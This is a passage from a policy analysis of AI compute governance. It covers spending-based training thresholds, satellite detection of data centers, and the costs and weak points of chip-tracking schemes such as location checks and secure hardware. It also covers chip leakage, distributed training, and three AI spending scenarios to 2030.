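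Another advantage of a spending test over a FLOP figure is that the amount of compute it corresponds to rises automatically as chips get cheaper. At the prices above, $100 million buys 0.6 to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP today and would buy about 1.8 to 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 2030. That increase is still much slower than the growth of the largest training runs.

A spending limit is difficult to apply because the law has to define how compute is priced. If each company used its own costs, Google could buy about three times as much computing power in TPUs before reaching the limit as a company buying Nvidia's chips. A law could avoid this by valuing all compute at the average rental price. A test based on all research spending would also count experiments, but companies could then move costs between research and other parts of the business.

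### Choosing a figure for 2030

The pace of algorithmic progress matters more for this choice than the spending forecasts. If a leading run keeps its present share of the world's compute, a threshold at a tenth of the frontier would be between 1 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, depending on the spending path. The compute needed in 2030 to match a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is much less certain. It could be anywhere from about 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, because small differences in annual progress compound over four years.

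No single threshold can suit both purposes, since one purpose requires a figure at least a thousand times higher than the other. Lawmakers could set a low, fixed threshold for cheap duties such as incident reports. For expensive duties such as outside testing or licensing, they could use a threshold that rises over time, combined with a company-size criterion. Regulators would also learn from smaller developers' incident reports when a model below the higher threshold should be tested.

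By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of frontier models and developers. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must favor tests that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two requirements well, but outsiders can usually estimate only an upper limit on it. The department can't change the definitions itself, so any new figures in them will require another act of the legislature.

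## Does more spending make AI easier or harder to govern through chips?

More spending makes the few frontier developers easier to govern through chips, because they need data centers that are impossible to hide and that hardly anyone can afford. It also makes it harder to stop everyone else from training a model of a given size, because more chips escape control as the total grows. Which effect matters more depends on whether the danger comes from the newest models or from abilities that get cheaper every year.

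### Larger sites are easier to find

Outsiders find AI data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how small a site can get before this method fails. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. They cite a computer program that detected every data center above 10 MW in a set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones.

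The leading sites are now far above that limit. The largest site had about 100,000 H100e in mid-2024, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million in 2026. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months.

Few companies can pay for such sites. Microsoft's Fairwater campus will cost more than $100 billion when it is complete. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend an average of about $180 billion each in 2026. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* points out that governments can regulate frontier training fairly easily as long as only a handful of the biggest companies can afford it.

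A regulator that can find a site may still miss a training run. Patel told Dwarkesh that the main stage of training Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 MW for about two months, although the company had gigawatts available. A regulator that watched only the record-breaking campuses could miss a run of that size, even though 200 MW is 20 times the threshold for satellite detection.

More spending doesn't make small sites easier to find, and better chips make them more powerful. Today, a 10 MW site running at half its top speed could do about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two months. If computation per watt triples by 2030, as its long-run growth rate implies, the same site could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ in that time, which is above California's threshold.

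### What it costs to check a chip

AI chips are so expensive that checking them costs little by comparison. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that checking chips' locations by signal delay would cost under $1 million for firmware, the chip's built-in software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for trusted servers. Nvidia sold about a million chips in one quarter of 2025. Even if the system covered only that many, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year, or about 0.03% of the price of a B300. Covering more chips would lower the cost per chip.

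The check would also barely slow the chips. It relies on an identity check that, according to NVIDIA, is typically a one-time step at startup and adds no delay to users' requests.

The government's costs look small too. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require ten more employees at BIS and cost the agency $12 million through 2031. The budget office expects companies to spend less than $214 million a year supplying information. That figure excludes the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because the office doesn't count conditions attached to export licenses as new mandates.

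Stronger methods need changes to the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a chip with 10,000 tiny circuits spread across it. Each circuit checks a license and counts down an allowance of computation. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100's silicon.

Epoch AI estimates that a wafer for Nvidia's B200 costs $17,000, that each B200 uses two large pieces of silicon, and that about 60% of the pieces work. If about 60 pieces fit on a wafer, the silicon in one B200 costs around $940, and 1% of it costs about $9. Design work and protection against tampering would cost much more.

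*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a more secure system, in which a separate processor checks what the chip is doing and a sealed enclosure surrounds both. It suggests that developers could accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in normal conditions, or 5% if regulation required it. These are design goals, so the real cost could be higher. If AI spending reached $3 trillion a year, 1% to 2% would be $30 billion to $60 billion.

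Checking a whole site at once may be cheaper. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every data cable that enters or leaves a data center. The equipment would record a short digital fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data, confirm that it matched the fingerprint, and check whether the work broke any rules. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

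The cheapest methods are also the easiest to cheat. A private fiber line can make a distant chip seem closer if the regulator bases its limits on ordinary internet delays, though no signal can travel faster than light. An attacker could also take over the trusted servers. The method doesn't work until someone installs the chip and connects it to a network, so smugglers can still divert chips in transit.

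Visits can be faked as well. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald discuss another check that would be harder to fake. BIS would pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a fraction *f* of all registered chips is missing, the chance that *n* requests find at least one missing chip is

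1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of chips are missing, 59 requests give a 95% chance of finding a missing chip, whether the world has one million chips or one hundred million. This is an advantage when spending is growing, because the number of requests needed doesn't rise with the number of chips. A loss that is large in number but small as a share takes more requests to detect. For example, if 100,000 chips out of 100 million were missing, the same chance of finding one would take about 3,000 requests.

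The method needs a registry of owners, and a failed request shows only that a chip is missing, so investigators would have to find out where it went. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for all of BIS's work in fiscal 2027, less than 0.05% of what nine cloud providers are spending on capex in 2026.

### New chips and old ones

At the latest pace of growth, a rule on new chips would cover 85% of the world's compute within two years, but the features it requires have to exist first. Location checks could start within about a year. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add secure hardware to all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. Ansari cites a longer estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread.

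Petrie and Aarne estimate that if work began now, secure hardware would become standard at the frontier between the second half of 2030 and the end of 2034. They add that it would take longer if growth in compute slowed, because new chips would then replace old ones more slowly.

The 42 million H100e in the world by September 2026 would remain outside the scheme. Owners could add some protections to chips already in use, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a secure add-on for checking location would require physical access to each chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that insecure chips may need replacing. At the latest average price of $12,700 per H100e, replacing all 42 million would cost about $530 billion, more than the world spent on AI chips in the past year.

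Starting early would reduce this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments that track every new chip need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Every year of growth before then adds to the number they would have to find.

### A small leak becomes a large number

Some chips will escape any scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in one database can be traced to their owners. They think most of the others could be traced too, which would leave roughly a million (5% of the total) unaccounted for. Many of these probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide.

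Suppose that 5% of the world's compute always escapes control and that AI spending reaches $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year in 2030.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute sold | 20 million H100e | 0.8–1.0 billion H100e |
| 5% outside control | 1 million | 40–50 million |
| A frontier cluster | 1.4 million (Colossus 2, in 2026) | 22 million (for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP) |
| 1% of the missing compute, in one place | 10,000 | 400,000–500,000 |
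| Time for that cluster to repeat Grok 4's training | 19 months | 12–15 days |

The missing compute grows from about 0.7 to about two frontier clusters of the time. Measured against a fixed amount of training, it grows 40-fold or more. As spending grows, a constant leak rate therefore undermines a fixed limit on training much more than a policy of keeping rivals behind.

Smugglers would still struggle to put that many chips together unnoticed. Even with more efficient chips, 400,000 to 500,000 H100e in one place would draw roughly 130 to 170 MW, and the site would be visible in satellite images. But inspectors would have to distinguish it from other data centers. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centers above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325, and there are surely more now.

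### Training across several sites

A developer can avoid building one conspicuous site by dividing training among several. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish between distributed training, where a developer links several data centers, and decentralized training, where many people contribute their own computers over the internet.

Large companies already use distributed training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centers. It also quotes Patel saying Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its sites.

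Splitting a training run across sites doesn't necessarily hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a 10 GW run split across a dozen sites, which would average more than 800 MW each. A 6 GW run, the size Epoch AI projected for 2030, would need at least 600 sites to keep each one below 10 MW. Repeating a run like Mythos's would need only about 20 sites of that size. Patel says training across sites is still hard to coordinate, so the number of sites matters.

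Kryś and colleagues also warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides its work to stay below a reporting limit, much as criminals divide bank deposits. Shutting down the training would also be harder, because several operators, perhaps in different countries, would have to act. Export controls would still help, because the developer needs the same chips however it arranges them.

Decentralized training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year from a small base. Epoch AI thinks that it could technically work at frontier scale but that its users are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade.

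### High profits and rival suppliers

High profits give other companies a reason to enter the market. By Epoch AI's figures, the memory in a B200 costs about $2,900, and memory and silicon together cost about $3,800, a tenth of the chip's estimated price. Packaging and other parts add to the cost, and memory has since become more expensive. In a market of $1 trillion a year, a rival with a 5% share would have $50 billion of revenue.

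The incentive extends to factories. Dwarkesh estimated that enough factory capacity to supply 1 GW of chips a year would cost about $6 billion, and that those chips could bring in more than $1 trillion of AI revenue over five years. Patel agreed that such returns would cause suppliers to expand, but said they would react slowly. He thought anyone who could persuade ASML to sell them an EUV machine for $400 million could later resell it for more than $1 billion.

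New factories would weaken control more than new chip designs would, especially if the factories were in countries that refused to cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

China's open effort is the larger concern, though it is still well behind. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Ansari warns that developing and spreading secure hardware may take about as long as chipmaking stays concentrated. Higher spending probably shortens the period of concentration, because it makes new factories more profitable.

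### Can governments restrain an industry they depend on?

Some people doubt that governments will restrain AI companies once their economies depend on those companies. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Epoch AI calls it a leading driver of growth in private investment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the largest American technology companies' spending on compute is about $670 billion in 2026, or 2% of GDP. Patel told Dwarkesh that AI infrastructure accounted for most US economic growth at the end of 2025.

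These figures overstate how much the economy depends on the boom, because much of the money pays for imports, such as chips made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea. Still, the dependence could grow. If worldwide AI spending reached $3 trillion a year and 70% of it went to the United States, that share would equal more than 6% of current US GDP.

So far, politicians have been quite willing to restrain the industry when voters ask. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed blocking new data centers, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the broadest of these efforts to fail. Opposition to data centers comes mostly from worries about electricity bills and jobs, and a regulator couldn't use a construction ban to find out who was using the existing chips or what for.

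Opponents of chip tracking mostly object to making it compulsory. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that required location checks could give attackers a way into the chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a mandate would make foreign customers suspect American control over the technology, though it accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to check locations voluntarily.

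Nvidia's trade association has questioned whether tracking is feasible, but Nvidia is developing its own location software. The software is optional for customers and should appear first on Blackwell chips. A voluntary system would help honest owners manage their equipment, but smugglers would leave it off. Concern about foreign customers' trust is more reasonable than doubt about feasibility, particularly if the channel used for tracking could later disable a chip.

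A House committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously despite the industry's objections, but those objections may still affect the details. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require officials to analyze costs, consult companies and recommend "cost-effective" mechanisms. This would give chipmakers a formal opportunity to argue for weaker mechanisms.

### Permits, power and tax breaks

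Data center builders need things that governments control, and the most valuable of these is time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW data center in the United States, worth about $10 billion over its life.

| Change | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|
| Starting a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Starting three months late | $178 million |

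One proposal is to offer faster reviews to projects that meet public goals, such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades. A government could add conditions about chips. At $44 billion per gigawatt, a 100 MW site costs about $4.4 billion to build. If secure hardware added 2% to that, the owner would pay an extra $88 million, half the cost of a three-month delay. Even an extra 5%, or $220 million, would be worth paying to open a year sooner.

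State tax incentives could carry similar conditions. Export policy already provides a precedent, because foreign data centers that BIS approves as Validated End Users must keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year.

Competition between governments limits this power. In the same model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the two most attractive of ten countries, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. India is offering foreign data center operators a 20-year tax holiday. A country might lose projects if it added a slow inspection process, but probably not if it asked for a chip registry in return for a quick permit.

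Companies can also avoid some of the pressure by generating power on site. They expect to do this at about 30% of planned US data centers, which would then depend less on the grid but still need permits for their turbines.

### Three paths to 2030

The three paths below start from chip spending of $400 billion in 2026 and assume that chips make up 40% of AI capex, get cheaper at their long-run rate and stay in service through 2030. On the first path, AI capex grows steadily to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion. On the second, it stays at $1.2 trillion from 2027, which would mean companies scaling back their current plans. On the third, it reaches $1.5 trillion in 2027 and then collapses to $250 billion a year.

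The table gives the share of all compute sold by the end of 2030 that a rule on new chips would cover, depending on when the rule starts. The 2030 column also gives the share of that compute that will be less than a year old at the end of 2030.

| AI capex | Rule starts January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 | Compute outside the rule if it starts in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches $3–4 trillion | 84–87% | 70–73% | 44–48% | 250–280 million H100e |
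| Levels off at $1.2 trillion | 73% | 55% | 31% | 210 million H100e |
| Falls sharply after 2027 | 34% | 25% | 14% | 160 million H100e |

**Spending reaches $3 trillion to $4 trillion.** Rules on new chips work best on this path, but there is little time to write them. A rule that started in January 2028 would leave about 130 million H100e of compute uncovered, and each year of delay would roughly double that amount. Location checks could be ready by January 2028, but secure hardware would be ready only if development went as fast as Petrie and Aarne think possible.

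The largest clusters would probably belong to fewer than ten companies. Ownership of smaller ones would be harder to track. If the five hyperscalers kept their 71% share, everyone else would own 240 million to 300 million H100e, more than ten times all the compute sold before 2026.

**Spending levels off near $1.2 trillion.** Regulators would have more time, because the largest training runs would grow more slowly and there would be less incentive to build new chip factories. But each rule would take longer to have an effect. It would need about six years to cover 90% of compute at this path's 2030 growth rate, compared with about four on the first path. The number of large owners would probably stay the same or fall, since small cloud companies that borrowed expecting faster growth might have to sell to the hyperscalers.

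**If spending falls sharply**, about 86% of compute would be more than a year old by the end of 2030, so a rule on new chips would achieve little. Governments would have to control chips that people already own. Few companies could pay for a larger training run, which would give regulators several years to prepare. But the chips for today's runs would be cheap and plentiful, and algorithms would continue to improve.

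The number of owners could rise quickly as lenders sold the equipment of failed cloud companies. On this path, the world would have about 140 million H100e at the end of 2027. If a tenth of this capacity were resold in lots of 1,000 H100e, there could be 14,000 new owners, each with a cluster too small for satellites to identify reliably. At a quarter of the 2026 price, each lot would cost about $3.2 million.

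A crash would also give governments an unusual opportunity to buy all of those used chips for about $45 billion, or to require registration and inspections in return for rescuing companies. Both would be much easier if a registry already existed when the sales began, because officials would otherwise have to trace thousands of private deals.
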